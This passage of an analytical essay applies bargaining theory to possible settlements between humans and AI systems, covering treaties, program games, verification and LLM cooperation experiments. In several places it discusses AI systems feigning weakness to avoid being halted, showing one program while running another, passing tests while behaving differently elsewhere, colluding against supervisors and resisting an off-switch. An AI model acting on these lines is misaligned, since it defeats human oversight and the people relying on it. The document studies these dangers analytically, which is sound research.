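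By the summer of 1940, Hitler could hardly doubt that Britain would stand firm. In July he ordered preparations for a landing in England, and on 1 August he ordered the Luftwaffe to destroy the Royal Air Force. Powell concludes that Germany attacked because Britain was standing firm, not because Hitler was unsure whether it would.

Powell admits that it is uncertain what Hitler would have done had he known that Britain would fight. He thinks Hitler would probably not have pressed Poland in the spring of 1939, because Hitler expected Germany's relative strength to peak between 1943 and 1945 and preferred to wait. Better information might have delayed the war by some years, but Powell doubts that it would have prevented it, since Hitler was willing to fight Britain sooner or later to get his way in the East.

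Whether constant power would have helped avoid war with Hitler depends on why no deal was possible. One explanation is that power was shifting, as shown by Hitler's forecast that Germany's relative power would peak in the 1940s. Few such forecasts by leaders survive on paper. Another is that a deal would itself have shifted power, because land in the East would have strengthened Germany and left Britain at its mercy later. Neither explanation depends on anybody inventing new weapons. A third possibility is that no offer could have satisfied Hitler's aims, in which case constant power wouldn't have helped at all.

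This case should make us cautious about expecting inspection to keep the peace between humans and AI systems. Inspection helps when both sides would settle if they knew the truth, but it can make conflict more likely when one side discovers that the other wants something it can't accept.

### Treaties that plan for their own revision

Most renegotiation doesn't involve war, and states often provide for it in their treaties. Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) examines a random sample of 234 treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and treats their clauses on duration, escape and withdrawal as answers to particular problems. When states can't tell how the benefits of an agreement will turn out, they tend to give it an end date so that they can bargain again once they know more. An escape clause suits temporary trouble because it lets a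 party suspend some of its duties without leaving the agreement.

Some countries without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Italy, didn't want to renounce them permanently before seeing how the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty affected them, so the treaty initially ran for 25 years from 1970, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Any member may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

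Giving a settlement an end date works well when the parties are uncertain about something that time will resolve. There might be less uncertainty of this kind after technological maturity, so a settlement between humans and AI systems could start with a trial period and then become permanent. But leaders and values will keep changing after any trial period ends, which calls for repeated reviews.

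Reviews give each side a chance to hold out for more, so they are safer when the existing terms continue until both sides agree to replace them. The Antarctic Treaty, which froze all claims to the continent, lets any of the main parties call a conference to review its terms after 30 years. That right took effect in 1991, and no party has used it.

Terms can also change because people stop accepting them. In 1903, Panama granted the United States control of the canal zone in perpetuity. By the 1960s, many Panamanians and much of the world regarded the arrangement as colonial, and riots over the zone in 1964 killed more than 20 people. The two countries signed new treaties in 1977, and Panama took over the canal at the end of 1999. The United States was vastly stronger than Panama throughout, but holding the canal against a hostile population had become less worthwhile, mostly because people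 were no longer willing to tolerate the old terms.

### Why the record has no case of constant power

No two states have ever had constant relative power for long. Researchers can test statistically whether peace is less stable when power shifts more, but they have to extrapolate beyond their data to estimate what would happen if power didn't shift at all. The three cases have the same limit. The Israeli-Palestinian case comes closest to constant relative power, because the balance was lopsided for decades, but even there each side's organisation and allies kept changing.

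The periods are also short. By 2026, the Korean armistice has lasted 73 years. If the risk of renewed war were 4 per cent a year, the chance of 73 years without war would still be about 5 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would be nearly half. So even this unusually long case is compatible with an annual risk that would make a thousand years of peace almost impossible.

Leaders died or lost office throughout the period these studies cover, and their deaths sometimes helped end wars. Stalin died in March 1953, and the Korean armistice followed within five months, though the front had barely moved. An AI system that kept the same aims indefinitely would not carry the same risk of a reckless successor, but its opponent could not wait for a more reasonable one either. Human values also changed over these decades, often along with wealth and military strength, so the record gives no reliable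 estimate of how often a change of values alone would reopen a settlement.

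## AI agents that can inspect and bind one another: models and tests

A state cannot show its rivals exactly how it will decide, and it cannot make itself unable to break a promise. AI systems are software, so they may be able to do both. If they can, several causes of conflict that remain when relative power is constant would disappear, at least between AI systems. A side that had bound itself not to attack would have no use for surprise, and a side that could prove its strength would never get an offer too low for a strong party to accept.

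Clifton describes two ways AI systems could inspect and bind one another. They could let the other side examine copies of themselves until it understood which commitments they had made, or they could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. On the optimistic view, sufficiently capable agents would therefore always find a bargain. That view leaves out parties that want to fight for its own sake. Humans could use these methods only in part, because they have no copies of themselves to hand over.

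A 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues, cited by Clifton, supports the optimists. Suppose agents have complete information, can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can all act on the same random signal. Then any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone is an equilibrium. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one side without being worse for the other. The random signal covers disputes over an indivisible stake, where the sides need a lottery whose result the loser accepts.

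### Programs that read each other

The table shows what each side can expect in the earlier first-strike example, with p = 0.5, d = 0.1 and f = 0.1. A strike counts as a surprise only if the other side holds back.

| | Second party holds back | Second party strikes |
|---|---|---|
| First party holds back | 0.50 each | First 0.36, second 0.54 |
| First party strikes | First 0.54, second 0.36 | 0.45 each |

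Each side gets more by striking, whatever the other does, so both strike and get 0.45, although both could have had 0.5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In a program game, each side submits a program that reads the other's code and then chooses whether to strike or hold back. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that holding back can then be an equilibrium. Suppose both sides submit a program with this rule: if the other program is identical to this one, hold back; otherwise, strike. The programs match, so both hold back and each side gets 0.5. If one side submits a different program, the other side's program strikes, which leaves the side that changed with at most 0.45. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. It works without a court, and the sides don't need to be patient, because the punishment comes in the same round as the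 offence.

Mutual attack can also be an equilibrium, though. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every equilibrium of the original game that involves no randomising survives when the players submit programs instead. If the other side's program always strikes, the best reply is still to strike.

Exact matching is also fragile, because two programs that would behave identically in every situation will attack each other if one contains an extra space. A sturdier program attacks unless it finds a proof, below some maximum length, that the other program will hold back against it. It is not immediately obvious what two copies of this program will do, since each holds back only if it can prove that the other will.

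Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, resolves this circularity. It says roughly that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. The two copies meet this condition because each holds back if it finds a proof that the other will. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that both copies find the proof and hold back if they can search through long enough proofs. The program is also safe from surprise attack, because it never holds back without proof that the other will too.

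The result changes if one program is more trusting and holds back unless it finds a proof that the other will strike. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when this program meets the cautious one, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. The trusting program is the cautious one with "strike" and "hold back" swapped throughout. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, swapping the two words in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must do opposite things. The cautious program never holds back against an attacker, so it must strike while the trusting one holds back. The trusting side gets 0.36 because the cautious side can't prove that it will hold back.

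A third kind of program simulates the other program instead of proving things about it. With a small probability ε it holds back unconditionally, and otherwise it does whatever the other program does against it. The chance of holding back unconditionally stops two such programs from simulating each other forever, but it also makes them slightly exploitable. If ε is 0.01, a program that always strikes gets 0.54 one time in a hundred and 0.45 otherwise. Its average of about 0.451 is still well below the 0.5 it would get from peace.

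### Disclosing strength on conditions

Hidden strength is harder to deal with than the temptation to strike, because a side may have good reasons not to reveal its strength. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) give the example of a country that could prove its army is strong by letting in inspectors, who would also discover its weak point, which the other country could then attack.

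The earlier single-offer example, in which the first party is either weak (p = 0.4) or strong (p = 0.7), shows why it would refuse. A strong first party gets 0.63 whether it proves its strength and accepts the fair offer or keeps quiet and fights. If proving its strength reduces its payoff even slightly, it keeps quiet, and war follows whenever the second party risks making the low offer.

Sometimes the ability to prove strength is enough to bring about disclosure. If a strong party could prove its strength without revealing anything else, it would lose nothing by doing so, and the other side would take silence for weakness. Economists call this unraveling. It can fail when disclosure is costly, when the other side can't tell whether a silent party is able to prove anything, or when the proof would reveal too much, such as a weak point.

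In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each party submits a program that decides whether to disclose private information and what to do, and both decisions can depend on the other party's program. The first party's program might open its records only to a program that will divide the goods according to what they show and use them for nothing else. If the second party's program doesn't meet these conditions, the first party keeps its records closed and fights.

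With this device, the two sides could agree that the first party gets 0.4 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. A weak party can't pass for a strong one, because it can withhold its records but can't fake them. If it withholds them, there is a war and it gets 0.36. The second party averages 0.45 when both types are equally likely, compared with 0.405 from attacking without learning the first party's strength. So both sides take part and there is never a war, whereas the best procedure without verifiable disclosure left a 21 per cent risk of war.

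DiGiovanni and Clifton prove this in general. They show that an equilibrium can produce any feasible division of payoffs that gives each party at least what it could expect if the others punished it while keeping their own secrets. Earlier theorems also required that no party could gain by lying about itself, but theirs does not.

The theorem requires each side to be able to read the other's program, know that it will run as written, and verify what the other discloses. The parties must also start with the same estimate of how likely each type is, share a source of randomness that both trust, and pick the same division out of the many that the theorem allows. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their result as an idealised standard that neither human institutions nor current AI systems meet.

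Their abstract result uses exact matching, but they also construct a program that simulates the other programs and cooperates with any that disclose and cooperate in return. With ε = 0.01, no player can gain more than about 2 per cent of the largest possible payoff by submitting a different program.

The same method might help with secrets that lose their value once the other side knows them. In an earlier example, the first party's p was 0.7 only because it had found a flaw in the second party's power grid. It could reveal the flaw to a program that had committed to keep giving the first party 0.63 after repairing it. The second party would do better than it would by fighting, and the first party would no longer depend on the flaw staying open. But power would have shifted to the second party, so the deal would last only as long as the commitment did.

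### A joint successor

The two sides could build one system together, give it their resources and make the treaty its goal, so that neither has to trust the other's later behaviour. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". If it worked, neither side would keep the means to break the agreement, and neither would have to keep spending on deterrence. In the earlier example, arms spending left each side with 0.42, less than it expected from war. If the joint system could guard the combined resources for 0.02 per period, each side would get 0.49.

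The difficulty then lies in the handover, because both sides have to check that the successor really has the agreed goal, and neither wants to give up its means of defence first. If they hand over resources in stages, each stage can shift p, which brings back the danger of shifting power. They also have to agree on the successor's design, and DiGiovanni lists the contents of a joint successor's specification among the things that AI systems might bargain over.

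Such a system would be the single enforcement system discussed under indivisible stakes, except that neither party would command it, so neither could switch it off when it acted against them. That would protect the settlement against cheating, but it would also make a mistake in the successor's goal hard to correct.

### Obstacles that belong to the early years

Clifton gives three reasons why capable AI systems might still fail to use these methods, and two of them depend on a race. First, designing a successor that others can inspect may take time and effort, and a system that does this while its rivals build up their strength could fall behind. Second, AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can build successors or inspect each other's workings, in which case they would be little better than humans at solving these problems.

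Both reasons would fade if power stopped shifting, since a party in no danger of falling behind can take centuries to design a treaty. DiGiovanni and Clifton add another early obstacle. Systems that different developers trained separately may be unable to read each other's commitments, because neural networks encode them implicitly across a huge number of parameters. Given enough time, the systems could build successors that share a readable format.

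Early choices can have lasting effects, however. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of developers who forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war killed all humans, nobody could approve a change that might limit the damage of later conflicts. A system could carry a rule like this into technological maturity, long after the reasons for it had gone.

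### Incompatible commitments

AI systems that can bind themselves to a treaty can also lock in a demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. Verifying such a commitment takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done.

At d = 0.1, neither side would give in to a demand for 0.6, because the remaining 0.4 is less than the 0.45 it would get from war. At d = 0.4, war is worth only 0.30 to each side. If only one side locks in a demand for 0.6, it gets 0.6 and the other accepts 0.4. If neither locks in, they split evenly, and if both do, they fight. In one equilibrium, each side locks in half of the time, war follows one time in four, and each side averages 0.45 instead of 0.5. The earlier model of tough demands has the same danger.

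One remedy is to make a commitment conditional, so that it lapses if the other side has made an incompatible one, but the Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this always works. If my commitment lapses whenever you have locked in a high demand, you have an incentive to lock one in, and foreseeing this, I may prefer an unconditional commitment. Clifton suggests that a hierarchy of bargaining procedures could help, with parties moving to the next one when their commitments clash. But he thinks no amount of credibility removes the problem completely, because agents sometimes have to commit without knowing what others have committed to. He also warns that a partial improvement in credibility could make conflict worse by encouraging more parties to make threats.

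DiGiovanni's 2026 model, from the same organisation, starts from this uncertainty. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, interact in two phases. In the second phase, they report their demands for a resource and the fallback each will carry out if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. Otherwise, each carries out its fallback, which could be anything from leaving the resource alone to starting a war.

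The first phase lasts until each agent knows exactly which program the other has committed to. During it, an agent can commit to limits on the program it will use, open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. Closing a channel can make sense because Bob gains from committing to a high demand only if Alice finds out and gives way. If she closes the channel, she shows him that he can't influence her. He can do the same, and then both may commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

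Most models of program games predict a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's program is the best reply to the other's. This presupposes that each side correctly anticipates what the other will submit. DiGiovanni drops that assumption, so in his model two rational agents can lock in incompatible demands because they guessed wrongly about each other. The theorems above remain true, but they establish only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. For simplicity, his model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that there is no private information and that only two agents take part. DiGiovanni expects that private information and imperfect credibility wouldn't change which remedies look most promising, but he hasn't yet shown this.

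This danger probably shrinks at technological maturity but doesn't disappear. Like holding out for better terms, it is smaller where the parties already have a settlement inside the bargaining range, and they face no deadline when power is constant. The danger grows again if the parties are physically so far apart that news of a commitment takes years to arrive.

### Limits on what one program can work out about another

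Clifton's third reason applies even without a race. A large civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that no short description captures it. Others could then find out only by running resource-intensive simulations of what it would do in many situations, and even then they would have difficulty checking that it had disclosed everything.

The proof-seeking programs have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They search only for proofs below a certain length, and failing to find a proof doesn't prove the opposite, so they can't always tell a side that would hold back from one that wouldn't. No general method can predict what every possible program will do, so Duclaux and colleagues, like others in the field, consider only programs that are sure to finish.

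These limits come from mathematics, so better technology won't remove them. But a party that wants others to trust it can hand the one decision that matters, such as whether to launch an attack, to a small, simple program that anybody can check, without being predictable in every other respect. The other side then has to know that this program actually controls the decision.

### Is the code on display the code that runs?

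DiGiovanni and Clifton name the difficulty of verifying a player's program as an obstacle to their own proposal. Duclaux and colleagues prove how much depends on such verification. In their terms, a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with another that does whatever the player likes and that the opponent can't tell apart from the first. If both players can do this, the program game has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game, leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise.

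Suppose each side displays a peaceful program but could secretly run a different one. A side that switches gets 0.54 instead of 0.5, because the other side's program has detected nothing unusual and still holds back. Both sides therefore switch, and each gets 0.45 again.

Inspection doesn't have to be perfect, however. Extending the paper's example with my own calculation, suppose the other side has a chance c of noticing the switch in time to strike as well. Switching is then worth 0.45c + 0.54(1 − c), which is less than 0.5 once c is above about 44 per cent. If war destroyed only 1 per cent of the goods, c would have to be above about 95 per cent. The more destructive war is, the less reliable inspection needs to be. But inspectors might also wrongly accuse an honest side. If this happened once in a thousand years on average, and war followed, the chance of a thousand years of peace would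 be about 37 per cent.

Duclaux and colleagues point out that if an opponent tests a program from outside on a set of sample situations, the program can behave well in those and differently everywhere else. Testing deters cheating only if the program can't tell a test from the real thing. DiGiovanni and Clifton guard against this by hiding from each program how deep in a chain of simulations it is running, since a program that knew it was only being simulated could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

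They also propose a way for two AI agents to inspect each other without giving away their secrets. Each places a copy of itself in a shared sealed box. The copies read each other's full code but can't act outside the box, and they report back only what both agents' programs have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents. But this inspection proves little about the systems outside. An agent could put an honest copy in the box and run a different version elsewhere, or the box itself could be rigged.

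Nobody knows whether technological maturity would let agents reliably verify one another's programs. Mature technology might include tamper-proof hardware that certifies which program it is running, but it would also include the best possible ways to fake such certificates and hide extra copies. The answer depends on whether checking is easier than hiding once both have reached their limits. If hiding is easier, program games add nothing to the ordinary bargaining model, and every commitment problem described earlier returns.

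### Making failed bargains cheaper

Since bargaining may fail whatever the parties do, some researchers try to reduce the damage when it does. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The parties don't need to agree on what would be fair. They make the same demands as before, and only the consequences of a clash change.

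One version is a surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob could instruct his AI agent to mind just as much if Alice burned $100. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She has the same chance of getting her way and pays the same if she carries out the threat, but doing so no longer harms Bob. The method depends on Alice believing that Bob's agent has the new goal, which is the verification problem again. It also fails if Alice wants to harm Bob, since burning money wouldn't hurt him.

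The other version is a renegotiation program. It acts as its owner's original program would, unless that would lead to conflict and the other side also uses a renegotiation program. In that case, both programs propose a less destructive outcome and adopt it if their proposals match. For instance, two AI systems that have failed to agree on a successor's values might both still try to take over, but without the doomsday device that one of them would otherwise have used.

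In the example where both sides may lock in a demand for 0.6, each gets 0.30 if both do. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues in which, under certain conditions, no party ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. Giving in yields 0.4 in this example, so if each side still locks in half of the time, the average payoff would rise from 0.45 to 0.475.

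But each side now has less to fear from a clash. Locking in 0.6 never does worse than holding back and sometimes does better, so both might always lock in. They would then clash every time and get 0.4 each, which is less than they had before the improvement. To prevent this, the parties have to bargain as if a clash were still as bad as before. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that an AI system would join such a scheme only if joining didn't lead the other side to raise its demands, and the center is still working out the exact condition.

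The other assumptions are also open to doubt. The parties have to choose the same improvement from several that favour different sides. The 2024 result depends on assumptions about the agents' beliefs and on each agent being able to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. Surrogate goals may work only if a party adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that advanced AI systems would probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that somebody might accidentally rule them out beforehand. Even when these improvements work, a settlement can still fail, though the failure is less destructive.

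### Language models that sign contracts

Researchers have begun to test some of these ideas on language models. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list private information and commitment problems among seven factors that could make groups of AI agents fail. They note that developers still test their systems in isolation.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It covers four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by being selfish but all lose if everybody is. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of players three times.

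They then added four arrangements that might help. In the first, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time. In the second, partners changed but could see each other's record. In the third, players could let a mediator with a published plan decide for them. In the fourth, players proposed contracts with payments that depended on what each of them did, and voted on which to use. The table shows the models' average payoff on a scale where 0 means everybody is selfish and 100 per cent means everybody cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones.

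| Arrangement | Average payoff | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, full record of past play | 23% | not calculated |
| Changing partners, shorter record | 32% | not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, nearly all the models behaved selfishly almost all the time. Binding agreements helped most, as the optimistic view implies. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repeated play, a full record, a mediator and contracts can all support complete cooperation in equilibrium, but the models reached between 23 and 80 per cent of it. The existence of a good equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that current models will find it, which fits DiGiovanni's doubts about assuming equilibrium.

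The models failed in several ways. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Claude was at times too generous under contracts and averaged only 56 per cent. When the models played the same partner repeatedly, they hardly responded to the chance of another round, unlike the students in the laboratory games. With changing partners, they cooperated more when the game was likely to end sooner, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

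The near-perfect scores in the last column depend on weaker players dropping out. That may happen in a market where customers switch to better models, but a settlement has to work with its existing parties, including the weaker ones.

These percentages measure payoffs, not how often the models reached an agreement, and the design left out most of what makes settlements difficult. Every player knew all the payoffs, so nobody could be tempted to gamble on a low offer. The rules of the game also enforced the contracts, which removed any doubt about whether the other side would honour them. The 80 per cent figure is therefore evidence about what current models do once the verification problem is solved, not about whether mature systems could solve it.

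An older experiment did include private information. Lewis and colleagues (2017), cited by DiGiovanni and Clifton, trained one AI agent to negotiate by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions earn, and another to imitate human negotiators. The reinforcement learning agent failed to reach agreement with humans more often. The theory of private information suggests this result, since a bargainer that presses harder for a good deal risks getting none. Both agents were far simpler than current language models.

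### Language models that read each other's code

Program games require players that can understand code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive names, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. The models did worse on programs that act partly at random.

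This figure measures something different from the 44 per cent chance of detection that was enough in the first-strike example, so the comparison is less encouraging than it looks. The programs were short scripts from a public library, and nobody had written them to mislead the reader. Predicting ten moves of such a script is very different from predicting whether another civilisation will keep a treaty.

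Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, a player could read its opponent's program from the previous round before writing a new one, and each program received the code of the program it faced. The researchers told some players to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anybody, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents. Both they and the plain payoff maximisers exploited the honest players only moderately.

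The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round. After that, the models mostly wrote programs that reacted to how the game had gone, so they were moving back towards ordinary repeated play. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread, reading code did not reliably produce cooperation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both honest and deceptive populations were stable, but in a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain maximisers took over completely.

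*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests a more practical form of program equilibrium. It replaces formal proofs with language models that approximately interpret an opponent's code. The change gives up the cautious program's guarantee, because an approximate interpreter can misjudge an attacker.

Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program could learn about the other in simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The more it could learn, the more cooperation was possible in equilibrium and the more cooperation emerged when successful programs spread. They find this as worrying as it is hopeful, because AI systems that can make peace with each other can also collude against the people supervising them. They mention reports on the 2026 attack by OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. Those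 agents shared a goal, so their cooperation is weak evidence that AI systems with opposed goals would keep an agreement.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals by writing 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checking whether a language model responded to both in the same way. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, and so did a method with three separate steps, in which the model decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The separation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in.

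The three-step method also interfered least with the model's behaviour in other situations. But the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, an old model, and the threats were written scenarios with no live opponent, so the tests don't show whether a real threatener would believe the agent and switch to the harmless threat.

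## Arguments about settlements between humans and AI

Goldstein gives three main reasons to expect war between humans and AI systems. First, AI systems keep getting stronger, so power keeps shifting. Second, the two sides will find it hard to judge each other's strength. Third, they lack most of the shared markers that human enemies have used to keep their wars limited. Only the first reason is about growth. To address the shifts in power, he proposes capping AI capabilities by limiting how fast they grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. Such a cap could come long before technological maturity, but much the same problems would remain.

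### What a cap on AI capabilities would end

He expects power to shift because AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as the systems get larger, and AI systems may speed up work on their own successors. Sudden jumps worry him most, since they leave less room for gradual concessions. A cap that held would end these shifts. It would also ease a fear he takes from research on ethnic conflict, that groups that used to live together peacefully can turn violent when the old order of status seems to be breaking down.

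Under a cap, unlike at maturity, there is still something left to invent, so either side can gain by secretly breaking the rule. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a situation in which humans would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable. If permission to keep running is worth 10 to the system, and evaluators would detect feigned weakness 60 per cent of the time, pretending to be weak is worthwhile whenever the system loses less than 4 by doing so. A system that cares about humans has the same reason to pretend, so humans learn nothing about a system's aims by catching it. This result holds only if highly capable systems are rare enough that humans would let a weak-looking one continue. A cap meant to stop power from shifting therefore makes strength harder to judge, and Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability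 alone.

Even if neither side misrepresented its strength, that strength would be hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. The two sides might fight over networks and data more than land, biological weapons are useless against software, and an AI system can decide in nanoseconds. Goldstein recommends better tests, research on how AI systems work inside, and war games. A cap would give all three time to catch up, but as long as peace held, there would still be no past war between humans and AI systems to learn from.

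Humans and AI systems could both find the odds of winning a war hard to judge and still agree on an estimate. Goldstein thinks they will disagree, partly because they may draw different conclusions from the same data, and partly because many humans will assume that AI systems can never be more than obedient tools. People who assume this put humans' chance of winning at 1. With d = 0.1, they expect 0.9 from war, while AI systems that correctly think the odds are even expect 0.45. These add up to more than 1, so no division can satisfy both sides. This contempt doesn't depend on growth, though a cap might encourage it, because the AI systems would stop surprising people.

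Some concessions would shift power even after growth had ended. Goldstein's example is an off-switch, which AI systems might resist because they couldn't pursue their goals once switched off. Suppose each side is equally likely to win a war, d = 0.1, and humans win any war in which the switch works. If it works with probability w, the AI systems' chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.5(1 − w). By Powell's condition, patient AI systems would rather fight than accept a switch that works more than about 22 per cent of the time, even if they kept the whole surplus from peace afterwards.

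The third reason, missing focal points, comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. His examples of lines that enemies can respect without talking include a shoreline, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and the first use of nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

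Nothing in that example depends on growth, so a cap wouldn't help. Goldstein suggests keeping civilian and military AI systems clearly apart and publishing price lists that match each human city to a cluster of computers, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. But he presents the lack of focal points as a reason why a war would escalate, and in the bargaining model that lack has a mixed effect on whether a war starts. If a war without limits destroys 40 per cent of the goods instead of 10, the bargaining range is four times as wide. The greater danger is a small clash that neither side knows how to stop. A long peace would probably reduce that danger, because both sides would have time to set precedents.

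Two other causes he mentions briefly would also outlast a cap. AI systems may make decisions so fast that humans have to rush theirs and make more mistakes. A human government in trouble at home may also find AI systems a convenient enemy, and some scholars explain Argentina's part in the 1982 Falklands War this way.

### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for something that would make peace more rewarding than conflict. They start from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which humans and AI systems each get 3,000 if they ignore each other. If one attacks while the other does nothing, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, since after a successful attack there might be no court left and nobody to sue.

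Ordinary courts can, however, enforce small contracts. A human firm could give an AI system computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. In their example, every trade is worth 3 to each side, so trading becomes more profitable than attacking after 1,667 trades, when a side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized.

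They leave out discounting and say that it would in general only mean that more trades were needed. That holds only if the parties discount very little from one trade to the next. An endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor per trade, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. A yearly discount factor of about 0.80 is enough if the two sides trade every day, but they have to be almost perfectly patient if they trade once a year. So the argument works best for an economy in which humans and AI systems trade constantly.

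Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium. If trade will be worth 10,000 in total, each side does better to keep the peace as long as it sees more than a one in six chance that the other will too. If trade will be worth only 6,000, that chance must be above one half. Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems these rights while the systems are still weak, because humans would then be giving up the profit from controlling them, which stronger systems could later take as evidence of good faith.

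Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies concern people who needed roughly the same things and had no prospect of replacing each other entirely.

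Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument fails for AI systems that could win with almost no losses or that have nothing to gain from trade. Such systems have no reason to keep the peace, and for these, they write, "We are dead either way." An AI that is better than humans at everything may still gain from hiring them, just as a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour gains by paying an accountant $300 for a tax return that would take the lawyer half an hour. But this depends on what the AI lacks. In their example, an AI that wants only to find prime numbers gains by hiring humans to look after its servers if it runs short of computer chips, since humans can live without advanced chips. If it runs short of energy, it gains more by cutting humans off, because humans need energy to live.

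Technological maturity seems likely to bring the bad version of this example closer. Once anybody can turn energy and raw materials into chips and robots at the lowest possible cost, chips are just another use of the energy that humans also need. A freeze under a cap could turn out better, because AI systems might still be short of something that humans supply.

Gains from trade also widen the bargaining range. Suppose p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, so each side expects 0.45 from fighting. If each side also gains 0.05 from trade during peace, it will keep the peace for a share of 0.40 or more, and a settlement that gives humans 0.58 and AI systems 0.42 is safe. If AI systems later use technology they already had to build enough robots to do without human work, they no longer gain from trade, and their 0.42 is less than the 0.45 they expect from fighting. The settlement reopens although neither side's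 chance of winning has changed.

### Peace on worse terms than before AI

Goldstein leaves out AI systems far stronger than humans because they would lose almost nothing by fighting. Mohseni focuses on these systems and asks how good a peaceful settlement would be for humans.

He starts from the premise that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the bargaining failed, which may be less than it had before the two sides met. So an agreement can be peaceful, waste nothing and have the consent of both sides, and still leave humans worse off than if nobody had ever built AI.

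The share of resources humans need to be as well off as before depends on how much more productive AI makes the resources they hold. In Mohseni's formula, if AI makes those resources 20 times as productive, humans need only 5 per cent of all resources. AI systems that don't care about humans will leave them that much only if humans have leverage, which can come from supplying something the AI systems need or from being able to do damage if talks fail. Once the AI systems no longer need what humans supply, a deal that leaves humans better off than before exists only if the damage humans could do, as a fraction of everything the AI systems could produce, is greater than the share humans need.

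If humans need 5 per cent of what the AI systems produce and could destroy 8 per cent of it, there is a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. If humans could destroy only 4 per cent, there is no such deal, because the AI systems would rather fight than hand over 5 per cent.

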